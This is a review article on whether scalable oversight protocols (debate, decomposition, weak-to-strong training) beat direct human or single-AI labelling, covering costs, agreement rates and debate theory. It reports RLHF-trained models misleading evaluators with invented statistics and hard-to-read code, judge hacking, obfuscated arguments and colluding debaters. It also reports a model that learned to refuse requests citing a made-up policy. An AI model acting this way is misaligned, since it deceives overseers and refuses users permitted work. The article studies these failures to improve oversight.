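# Do scalable oversight protocols beat simple baselines at today's scales?

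## The supervision problem and three proposed solutions

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system that may be better than its supervisor at the task. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the goal as reliable supervision, through labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after models reach broadly human-level performance. A scalable oversight protocol uses AI help to let a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger system. The best-known families are debate, decomposition and weak-to-strong training. Each adds steps, and therefore expense, to the ordinary practice of asking one person or AI model whether an answer is good.

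### How a model learns from judgments

A large language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of documents. After this stage, it can continue a passage but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train it further to make it an assistant, and much of that training relies on judgments of the model's output.

A label is a verdict on a single item, such as "this answer is correct" or "this program is unsafe". A preference is a verdict on which of two items is better, for example two explanations of opportunity cost. A reward is the number that a training algorithm is designed to increase. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question, each answer receives a reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make higher-scoring answers more likely. The judge is the person or weaker model whose verdict becomes the label or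 the reward.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores the main model's output, so nobody has to read every attempt. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which later recipes followed, used 33,000 prompts with comparisons to train the reward model, then 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

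An AI model can take over the judging, as in AI-feedback training (RLAIF), which is reinforcement learning with an AI judge's verdict as the reward. The judge often works from a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt. In an example that Lambert reproduces, the prompt asks for five mysterious artefacts for a museum exhibit. The judge uses the rubric to check that there are exactly five, that each comes from a different culture and period, and that the response meets other criteria, including style.

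Ground-truth training, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), does not use a judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, replaces the reward model with a function that checks the answer. If the model is asked for the sum of the primes below 20, for example, a few lines of code can compare its final answer with 77 and return a reward of 1 or 0. For a program, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which run the program on inputs whose correct outputs the developer already knows.

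Human and AI feedback both reward models for winning approval, which can diverge from quality. Lambert mentions models that learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful. Learning to win the judge's approval without being right is called judge hacking. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a strong bias. The difference matters for training because noise tends to average out over many labels, while a model can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

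### Why supervision gets harder

Length is the more obvious difficulty. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post on Google DeepMind's alignment blog, observe that when a model works by itself through a task with many steps, a single attempt can run to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It is impractical for people to judge such attempts quickly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, imagine a model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. A human reviewer could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user intended or is safe to run.

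The other difficulty is that the model may be better at the task than the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by what the supervisor can still do. On the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the model to imitate. On harder ones, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip. On still harder ones, an answer's flaws may be too subtle for the person to notice. Someone could point the flaws out, but the person would then have to judge whether each alleged flaw is real, which may be just as hard as finding it.

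These difficulties call for different remedies. Paying competent readers to spend more hours would solve the problem of length, but more hours would not enable a beginner at Go to judge a champion's moves. In practice the two difficulties occur together (a long research report is likely to contain claims that its reader cannot check), which is one reason it is hard to predict how much help a judge needs.

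Many tasks also lack an automatic check, even when they look technical. A test suite shows whether code passes the tests, but whether another engineer could maintain the code is a matter of judgment. Brown-Cohen and Kenton call such qualities fuzzy and think nearly every task has some. They expect developers to increasingly use current AI systems to reward the next generation, while people design the rules and audit the results instead of reading every answer. If they are right, the judge that needs help will often be an AI model too.

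### Debate, decomposition and weak-to-strong training

In debate, two models argue before a judge, who decides which answer is right or whether a proposed answer is correct. Suppose a model offers a forty-line proof that the judge cannot follow as a whole. A critic, meaning the model that attacks or checks a proposed answer before the judge decides, objects that line 23 divides both sides by x − y, which is invalid if x equals y. The judge now has only that step to examine. The first model replies that line 4 assumed x to be greater than y, and the judge turns to line 4. Because the exchange follows a single path through the argument, it can stay short even when the proof is long. Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They support it with formal results for idealised debaters, but say that whether it holds in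 any given setting is an empirical question. The claim fails if the critic can win with a false objection that sounds good, or if nobody finds the real flaw.

Decomposition splits a task into parts small enough for the supervisor to judge, then combines the verdicts. The standard example is summarising a book by chapters. A judge compares each chapter with its summary, then compares the summary of the whole book with the chapter summaries, so no single comparison requires reading the whole book. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) built a version of this at OpenAI, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their program cut a novel into passages, a model summarised each passage, and the same model then summarised groups of summaries until one remained. The model learned from summaries that people wrote or compared at each level. Wu and colleagues estimated that naive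 data collection, in which a person reads the entire book, would cost over 50 times as much per data point.

The saving depends on whether the parts can stand alone. A passage from late in a novel may make no sense without what came before, so Wu and colleagues gave the model its earlier summaries as context. A program can split a book mechanically because the text is already in order, but for a report on climate policy, someone first has to decide which questions are worth asking, such as "how effective is reducing food waste?" Wu and colleagues say it is an open question how many natural tasks split cleanly.

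In weak-to-strong training, a weak model acts as the judge without any help, and a strong model trains on its labels in the hope that it will do better than them. Suppose a small model sorts film reviews into favourable and unfavourable but keeps misreading sarcasm. A large model trained on its labels might learn to reproduce those mistakes. But the large model probably already has a good grasp of what a favourable review is, and the labels may only point it towards that concept, in which case it will get the sarcastic reviews right. Burns and colleagues bet on the second outcome, in which the supervisor only has to draw out what the strong model already knows. In their test, a small model learns the task from correct labels and then labels new examples. One copy of a large model trains on those labels, and another trains on correct labels to provide a ceiling. The usual score is the performance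 gap recovered, which is the share of the gap between the weak model's performance and that ceiling that the method closes.

Burns and colleagues reserve the term "scalable oversight" for methods that improve the supervision, and describe their own as generalising beyond that supervision. The two approaches are distinct but could be combined, with a protocol improving the labels before the strong model trains on them. A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose how much to spend on each.

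### Sandwiching

These protocols are hard to test, because if nobody can tell whether the strong model is right, nobody can tell whether the protocol worked. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching, which Bowman and colleagues developed into an experimental design. The experimenter picks a task on which the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model by any means except expert help, including expert-written materials. The experts only check the results at the end. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model that has absorbed a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense, and clinicians would then grade the outcome. The non-experts are in the position everyone will be in with a superhuman model, except that experts can still catch their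 mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. Their participants could chat with a 52-billion-parameter language model but not retrain it, and the researchers used existing answer keys in place of the experts. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, which asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes, which was not enough time to read the whole story.

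| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| Person with model | 75 | 77 |
| Four people with model, vote weighted by confidence | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates; no time limit on QuALITY) | 90 | 94 |

Through ordinary conversation with the model, people did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. The experiment was small, though, with four participants counted per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues had excluded a fifth person from each group who, unaided, scored above the model (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY) and so was hardly a non-expert. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which people supervising a stronger system in practice would not. When the group vote on an MMLU question reached its maximum confidence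 of 99%, the answer was correct only 81% of the time. The conversations also took time, averaging almost eleven turns on MMLU.

The result is now out of date. With plain prompting, the 2022 assistant did no better on MMLU than an unaided participant, but such tests are too easy for today's models. When Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for tasks to use in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, they found that most available benchmarks either were saturated, leaving models little room to improve, or had unreliable labels.

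Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) kept this design in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* but replaced the non-experts with weaker AI models, which made experiments cheaper and faster. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give another reason for the substitution in the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*: a weaker model judging a stronger one resembles a future in which each generation of models supervises the next. An AI judge is the right test subject for that future, but it is a less certain stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues warn that the weak models in their own set-up may not make the same kinds of errors as people.

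### Reaching a verdict and training a model

A developer can use the same protocol in two ways. At verdict time, the strong model is already trained. It gives an answer, the protocol runs, and the judge accepts or rejects the answer. The protocol is evaluated by how often the judge is right. At training time, the judge's verdicts become the reward, repeated thousands of times, and the protocol is evaluated by how good the model is afterwards.

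Verdict-time use takes resources for every answer that anyone wants checked, whereas training-time use takes a lot at first and then potentially none, because the developer can drop the protocol once training ends. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model trained by debate can just state its answer, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton likewise keep only the first model's opening response at deployment. For the same reason, they are not very concerned if the critic lies during training, as long as the first model's answers are correct.

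Most experiments have measured the judge's accuracy on models that were never trained against that judge. In 2024 Kenton and colleagues acknowledged that this is a proxy, and that the theory of debate predicts accurate supervision only once the debaters have converged in training. The proxy can mislead in either direction. A judge that does well on ordinary answers may do badly after the model has spent thousands of training steps learning which wrong answers it accepts. Conversely, a protocol that adds little accuracy at first may prove worthwhile later if it makes the judge harder to fool. Accuracy figures also combine two kinds of error that affect training differently. As Elasky and colleagues point out, accepting a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

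Using a debate's verdict to catch a model that may already be working against its developers has its own weakness, because two such models could collude to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton therefore see debate mainly as a way to train models that are not yet that badly misaligned.

### The question

Whether a protocol works depends on the baseline it is compared with. The natural baselines are direct human labelling and answer-only judging, in which an AI judge sees the question and the proposed answer but no arguments. Experiments often use other baselines. In direct question answering, the judge answers the question without help from the stronger model. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, which it either chose itself (open consultancy) or was assigned (assigned consultancy). Beating a consultant that has to defend the wrong answer half the time is little evidence that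 a protocol would beat answer-only judging.

Training on ground-truth labels provides an upper bound for oversight protocols, not an alternative to them, because the protocols are meant for tasks without such labels. Kenton and colleagues remark in the 2026 paper that a developer who had correct labels would use them. Yet researchers test the protocols on mathematics and code, where results can be checked automatically, to learn about tasks that have no such check.

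The comparison has to count costs on both sides, because the money for a second model's arguments could instead buy more human labels or a stronger judge. The answer will probably change with the task and with the gap in ability between judge and model, so a finding about the models of 2022 may not hold for those of 2026. The question is therefore whether, for a given task, judge and stronger model, a dollar spent on the protocol buys more correct verdicts, or a better trained model, than a dollar spent on direct human labelling or a single AI judge.

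## How accurate and how costly direct human labelling is

In direct human labelling, a person reads the model's output and judges it without help from another model. Each judgement costs roughly the person's hourly rate multiplied by the time it takes. In 2026 that can be a few cents for a social media comment or hundreds of dollars for a legal document. Reliability also varies, and people tend to disagree most about work that is expensive to judge.

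### What a label costs

Hourly pay depends largely on what the labeller has to know. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026) puts the median rate for AI training work at $50 an hour in early December 2026, based on 3,262 advertised rates. The same job board gives a median of $60 for evaluating code in *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) and $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents in *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that recruiters were advertising $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and $400 for attorneys. Median rates for law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 across platforms. All of these figures are wages, so a developer also has to pay whatever the platform charges.

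Judging a short chat answer takes a person about a minute. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each judged 100 conversations for helpfulness and 100 for harmlessness, averaging 57 seconds or less per judgement. When they also explained their reasoning aloud, the total rose to about six minutes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that comparing two chat answers costs $0.10 to $0.70. Simpler verdicts can cost less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a hate-speech label on a TikTok comment cost 8.3 cents, a quarter of which went to the recruitment platform.

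The advertised price of a crowd label can understate its real cost, because some workers are careless. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowdworkers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several, at a nominal 41 cents per example. The researchers discarded so many workers' answers that each usable example cost 93 cents. Examples labelled by carefully recruited local students cost 69 cents each.

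Expert questions take longer. In *MRMR* (2025), annotators needed ten minutes for a question in their own academic field, and a second person needed four minutes to validate the result. The project paid $7 an hour, so each question cost about $1.60. At the $90 hourly median for science roles in the US, the same 14 minutes would cost $21.

Finished professional work costs much more to grade. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experienced professionals to compare documents, spreadsheets and other work products from 44 occupations. Grading took an expert 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at median wages. They note that the true market price is probably higher because their graders were unusually experienced. At $400 an hour, a lawyer would cost more than $700 for the same 109 minutes.

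The cost of judging a code change depends on how closely someone has to examine it. *MAADBench* (2026) describes an earlier project in which people recorded in detail the errors in AI agents' attempts at SWE-Bench, a set of bug reports from real software projects. For each attempt, one person spent 40 minutes annotating and four rounds of verification took 20 minutes each, for a total of two hours, or $120 at the median rate for code evaluation. A plain accept or reject would take less time.

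Long agent runs, in which a model works through a task over many steps, show a similar spread. Annotators for *Counsel* (2026) already had an AI judge's list of suspected errors, and took about 20 minutes per run on customer-service tasks and 30 minutes on data-analysis code. Annotators for *AgentHorizon* (2026) recorded themselves doing 850 computer tasks. The recordings averaged only about 12 minutes, but the review stages took 3.15 hours per recording. At $50 an hour, the review alone would cost about $158 per recording.

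### How often people agree

If two competent people give different verdicts on the same item, at least one of them is wrong or the question has no settled answer. The table compares how closely people agree with each other and with an AI judge. It covers objective checks on professional work, such as whether a computed value is within tolerance (*MKA* (2026)); answers to questions about long chat histories (*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026)); the professional work in GDPval; and scores for open-ended business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026)).

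| Percentage agreement | Between people | Between people and AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Objective checks (*MKA*) | 99.8 | 96.2 |
| Answers about chat histories (*Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval*) | 93 | 91–93 |
| Which professional work product is better (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 71 | 66 |
| Scores within ten points of each other on business cases (*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*) | 47 | 40 |

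The rows use different measures, so small differences between them mean little, but the overall drop in agreement is large. People agree almost perfectly on factual criteria, but even professionals with years of experience often disagree when they have to weigh accuracy against structure, style and relevance.

How consistently people label a run seems to depend less on its length than on the question they are asked. Graduate students in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) read the full history of an agent's run on a computer and marked each item of a rubric. Two of them agreed 89% to 99% of the time, depending on the agent, on whether the run had fully succeeded. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the cause of failure in runs that were known to have failed. They agreed on which role in the system was responsible in 66% of cases and on the exact step in only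 40%, and more than a third of their answers were over 20 steps apart. Developers can therefore expect fairly consistent labels if they want a pass or fail on each run, but not if they want to reward or punish individual steps.

Agreement is not accuracy, however. Two people who make the same mistake agree perfectly, and measuring accuracy requires tasks with known answers.

### When wrong answers look right

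*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) used such tasks to test whether training on human approval makes wrong answers harder to spot. People judged outputs that small language models produced before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

One task used QuALITY, the reading test from the sandwiching experiment. The model chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers saw the story, the question and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote short programs. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for a verdict on a story question and up to $9 for one on a program, with correct verdicts earning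 the most. They sampled 250 questions for each task.

In training, Wen and colleagues used automated stand-ins for human evaluators to provide the reward. For the story questions, they tried a reward model that imitated human verdicts on this task and a general one that had learned from people's preferences between chatbots. For programming, they rewarded code that passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

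| Before → after RLHF, in percent | Story questions, task-specific reward | Story questions, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9 → 58.5 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 31.3 → 45.7 |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 41.0 → 65.1 | 46.7 → 70.2 | 29.6 → 47.9 |
| Evaluators who made more errors afterwards | 71 | 76 | 90 |

People approved of the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the models had barely improved at the tasks. The evaluators kept up their effort, using the full three minutes on the stories both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Training had made the models better at inventing statistics and quotations, and at keeping an argument for a wrong answer consistent. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators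 wrote.

This experiment is now controversial. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the story. The model being trained saw only the opening, which in 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. When the model cannot find the answer and the reward model cannot check it, training can teach little except how to sound convincing. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

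Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model, giving both models the whole text. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, the opposite of the original result. They did not repeat the human evaluation or rerun the other two settings. Wen and colleagues responded that they had left information out deliberately, because a person in a hurry cannot check a long text either.

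The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but it has little effect on the measurements of the evaluators' accuracy. The evaluators had the story, but three minutes was not enough time for a text of about 5,000 tokens, and they accepted most of the trained models' wrong answers. Even before RLHF, they were wrong on more than 40% of questions with two options, where guessing would give a 50% error rate.

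More time does not necessarily solve the problem, though. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always right, and let them check its long answers online. After checking, participants were more confident in the model's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues point to confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and automation bias (assuming that a machine is right).

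They also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which made its results look less encouraging. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Participants may have done well by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. That strategy beats either the person or the model alone as long as each knows things the other doesn't, but it stops helping once the model knows everything the person knows.

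Wenbin Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that human annotators and AI judges often fail to notice when an experimenter swaps the preference they gave for its opposite.

### Random and shared errors

More labels help when mistakes are random, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, because other labellers are unlikely to make the same mistake on the same item. If three people are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 90% of the time. More labels help much less when labellers share a mistake. For example, if an invented quotation would fool nearly everyone, a hundred labellers will approve the answer almost as readily as one.

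The programming data from Wen and colleagues make it possible to tell the two apart. Different evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but only 0.49 with actual correctness. If the evaluators had erred independently, only the truth would have linked their verdicts, and the correlation between them would have been about 0.49 × 0.49, or 0.24. So the evaluators must also have been responding to something else. A likely candidate is success on easy tests, since passing the two simplest ones had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts.

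If labellers' errors are mostly random, a scalable oversight protocol has to beat the cheap remedy of asking another person. If labellers share the same errors, that remedy fails, and a critic that points to the invented quotation could help a lot. A developer can't tell which situation applies from high agreement between labellers, because shared errors raise agreement.

### A single AI judge

A single AI judge is the cheap substitute for a human labeller. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 TikTok comments for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. This was less than a seventieth of the human price.

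The saving depends on the model, however. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) puts the cost of labelling an example with about 10,000 tokens at no more than $0.0025 for a model on the researchers' own machines, but around $0.36 for the expensive GPT-5.2 Pro. Three crowdworkers together cost £0.41 per example, or roughly $0.18 each, so a GPT-5.2 Pro label cost about twice as much as one human label. A developer who wants the strongest judge may save nothing on easy, short items.

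A good AI judge agrees with people almost as often as people agree with each other. In the table above, it trails human agreement by a few points at most in three rows and by seven in the other. It does worse on agent runs in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), where people checked an AI judge's findings about fabricated information in industrial workflows and agreed with the judge only 60% to 65% of the time.

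Average agreement also says little about the kind of error. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026) compared seven AI graders with teaching assistants on student projects, for up to 100 points. All seven were harsher on average. Claude Opus 5.5 marked 41 points lower than the assistants, and GPT-6 Sol 48 points lower, while Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 10 points lower. Yet Opus 5.5 had the highest correlation with the assistants' marks, at 0.74, which means that it ranked the projects most like they did. (The assistants may have been generous, so the gap is not purely the graders' error.)

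Whether such harshness does damage depends on how the grades are used. With a fixed pass mark, the harsher graders would fail much acceptable work. In the common form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same question relative to their average, a constant penalty cancels out, but a bias towards particular features does not, because some answers have those features and others do not.

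Several biases of this second kind are well known. Patwardhan and colleagues cite evidence that models recognise and favour their own writing. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites work on position bias, where a judge prefers an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and on phrases that raise a judge's score regardless of the answer. A developer can largely remove position bias by showing the answers in both orders. Self-preference is harder to remove when the judge and the trained model come from the same family.

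Different AI judges can also share a weakness. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained a small model against an AI judge that reasons before scoring. The model learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare the refusal appropriate. The larger model that the judge had learned from rated these responses highly, and so did GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, so a panel of these judges would have favoured them too.

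### Where direct labelling still works

People remain a good choice when an item is short and the criterion is clear. Three graders of Linux exams in *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) gave almost identical marks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Human labelling also suits objective checks on professional documents and simple judgments of chat answers. It can work for pass-or-fail verdicts on an agent's runs too, if a rubric defines success and the developer needs only hundreds of verdicts. In these cases, there is little human error for a protocol to remove.

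Training can require far more labels than people could supply, even when each one is easy. The longest runs by Liu and colleagues lasted 1,200 steps with a batch of 1,024 answers, so the judge had to score at least 1.2 million answers. The Skywork team of fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week and would have needed roughly eight to twelve years to label that many. Developers therefore use human labels to train or check an automatic judge, and direct labelling in the strict sense is now used mainly for evaluation and audits.

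Even a single human verdict is impractical when the output is very long. A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words. Reading them at 250 words a minute takes 50 hours and costs $3,000 at the median rate for code evaluation, before any checking. An AI judge using GPT-5.2 Pro could read the same run for $21, the price of a million input tokens. Both costs grow with length, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that some attempts reach millions of tokens. Researchers already avoid relying on human labelling alone for much smaller jobs. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding-agent runs with more than 63,000 steps in total, which the researchers considered prohibitively expensive to annotate entirely by hand. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations with supporting evidence, and two people then reviewed each failed run and settled every label.

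## What the theory promises and what the constants cost

In theory, a debate judge can reach the right verdict on a very long piece of work after reading almost none of it. Since 2018, researchers have proved several such results using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require. The proofs often leave out constants and make generous assumptions about the debaters. Both matter to anyone choosing between a debate and ten hours of an expert's time.

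### Debate and PSPACE

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a fast algorithm and asked which questions a debate could settle. A fast algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square. Alone, this judge can answer only questions in the class P. If one model proposes a solution, the judge can also settle problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find. If two opposing models debate for a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no time limit. These include perfect play in board games of limited length and counting the items in an exponentially large collection.

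Counting primes shows how this works. Suppose the first debater claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. It has to say how many lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two counts add up, and the critic names the half with the wrong count. They repeat this on that half until, after about 20 rounds, only one number is left, which the judge tests for primality. The judge does about 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. If the first debater had given the true count, the critic would have had no wrong half to name.

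The critic wins because it knows which half is wrong. The theorem assumes the critic has this knowledge by assuming optimal play, which may require unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels from the digit's strokes, and 48.2% when given four. In the debates, both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels, which they could not falsify. The judge then chose between the two digits. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images when the debaters revealed six pixels and 85.2% when they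 revealed four. When the dishonest debater did not have to name its digit at the start, these figures fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

The debaters in this experiment were a search program rather than trained models. The program chose each pixel after trying thousands of continuations against the judge itself, so the results approximate the optimal play that the theory assumes. The baseline was random pixels, so the experiment did not test whether a single honest helper choosing the pixels would have done just as well. The experiment also relied on information asymmetry, where the debaters can see a source that the judge cannot. This is easier to arrange than having debaters who reason better than the judge, but it is a different kind of advantage.

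### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics questions with people as both debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters might know that the conclusion was wrong, yet neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem.

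Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves it is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. At least one of these statements is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. If the honest debater challenges a true one, the dishonest debater wins. The dishonest debater can also keep splitting the range, which makes a lucky guess less and less likely.

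Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality. Their physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones. To build such an argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost any conclusion.

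Honest arguments can look just as unwieldy. Barnes and Christiano drew up two, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half of it filled in. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single claim.

They concluded that a debate is trustworthy only if checking steps at random would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it holds up unless many steps are wrong. They note that a developer who can check that many steps could more simply have both debaters write out their full arguments and give them to a model trained to imitate a human checker. That is close to using a single AI judge. Obfuscation therefore removes much of debate's expected advantage over the baseline on long, fragile arguments.

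### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoided the problem by giving up the gradual narrowing. In the basic version, the first debater writes out its whole argument at the start, in steps a person could judge. The critic points to one faulty step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater can win with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the argument.

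That number can still be enormous if people disagree. Suppose a model reviewing studies of caffeine and exam results has to decide whether one study contains a clear methodological flaw. Under the protocol, the model states how likely a human rater is to see such a flaw, say 75%. If the critic disputes this figure, the judge polls human raters. The precision of the poll depends on a quantity K, which limits how much small shifts in the raters' probabilities can change the final result. If K is 1, shifting every judgement by one percentage point changes the probability of the final answer by at most one point.

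Even in that favourable case, the published protocol needs about 20 million answers to the disputed question, which would cost $2 million at ten cents each. The constants in the proof are loose, and a computer-checked version of the theorem uses different ones. But the published protocol has to detect errors of about a sixth of a percentage point, and an opinion poll with that margin of error at 95% confidence would need roughly 350,000 answers. The number of answers required grows with the square of K.

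Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated in *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) how little a judge needs to read when there is no such disagreement. They treat the task as a circuit, a network of gates that each compute a simple function of two bits. The first debater writes down the value of every gate, and the critic then gives the address of one gate whose value does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads the address, the gate's claimed value and its two inputs, at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits in total. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits, 20 of which are the address.

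They also prove that this approach works for every problem debate can efficiently decide, with the judge reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The constant of proportionality is too small to matter here. If the judge's checking procedure for an n-bit input takes n³ gates, the judge reads about 63 bits for a million-bit input. No protocol could do much better, because the judge must read at least log₂ n bits whenever the answer depends on the whole input.

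The judge can read so little because the first debater has to write out a million values and the critic has to find the wrong one. If each step were a 50-token sentence instead of a bit, the argument would run to 50 million tokens, and it would cost about $1,050 for GPT-5.2 Pro to read it once. A critic that reads all of it has already done the work of a single AI judge. With the protocol, though, nobody has to trust the critic's verdict, because the judge can check the alleged error. Whether this justifies the expense of the written argument depends on how often an unaided AI judge would be wrong.

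Some arguments are too long for anyone to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about doubly-efficient debate, considers a model that has learned efficient shortcuts from its training data. Justifying a shortcut in steps small enough for people to judge might take about as many steps as there are items in the training set. Suppose the model solves a problem in 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 of these smaller steps to justify. A full explanation has a million steps. If the critic picks one of the model's steps and the first debater expands only that one, they need just 2,000. But the critic then has to know which of the model's 1,000 steps is wrong, and the obfuscated arguments problem returns.

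### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, keeps the gradual narrowing but does not require the critic to find the flaw. The revised version, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), corrects an error in the original main theorem. The first debater, the prover, splits its claim into sub-claims, and the critic, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks a sub-claim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. Human judgement decides the last round. After the first round, the prover gains only when it is right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more from larger errors.

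Suppose one of 100 sub-claims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each sub-claim a 99% chance of being true and still reject the argument as a whole. Whichever sub-claim the prover picks, the estimator will probably be off by only one percentage point, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw.

In exchange, an honest prover needs an argument that can survive some doubt about its parts. An argument step is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim has probability at most ε of being reversed, the conclusion has probability at most ρ × ε of changing. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. If the conclusion needs all q sub-claims to be true, ρ equals q. The protocol rejects correct arguments that are too unstable because it cannot distinguish them from obfuscated false ones.

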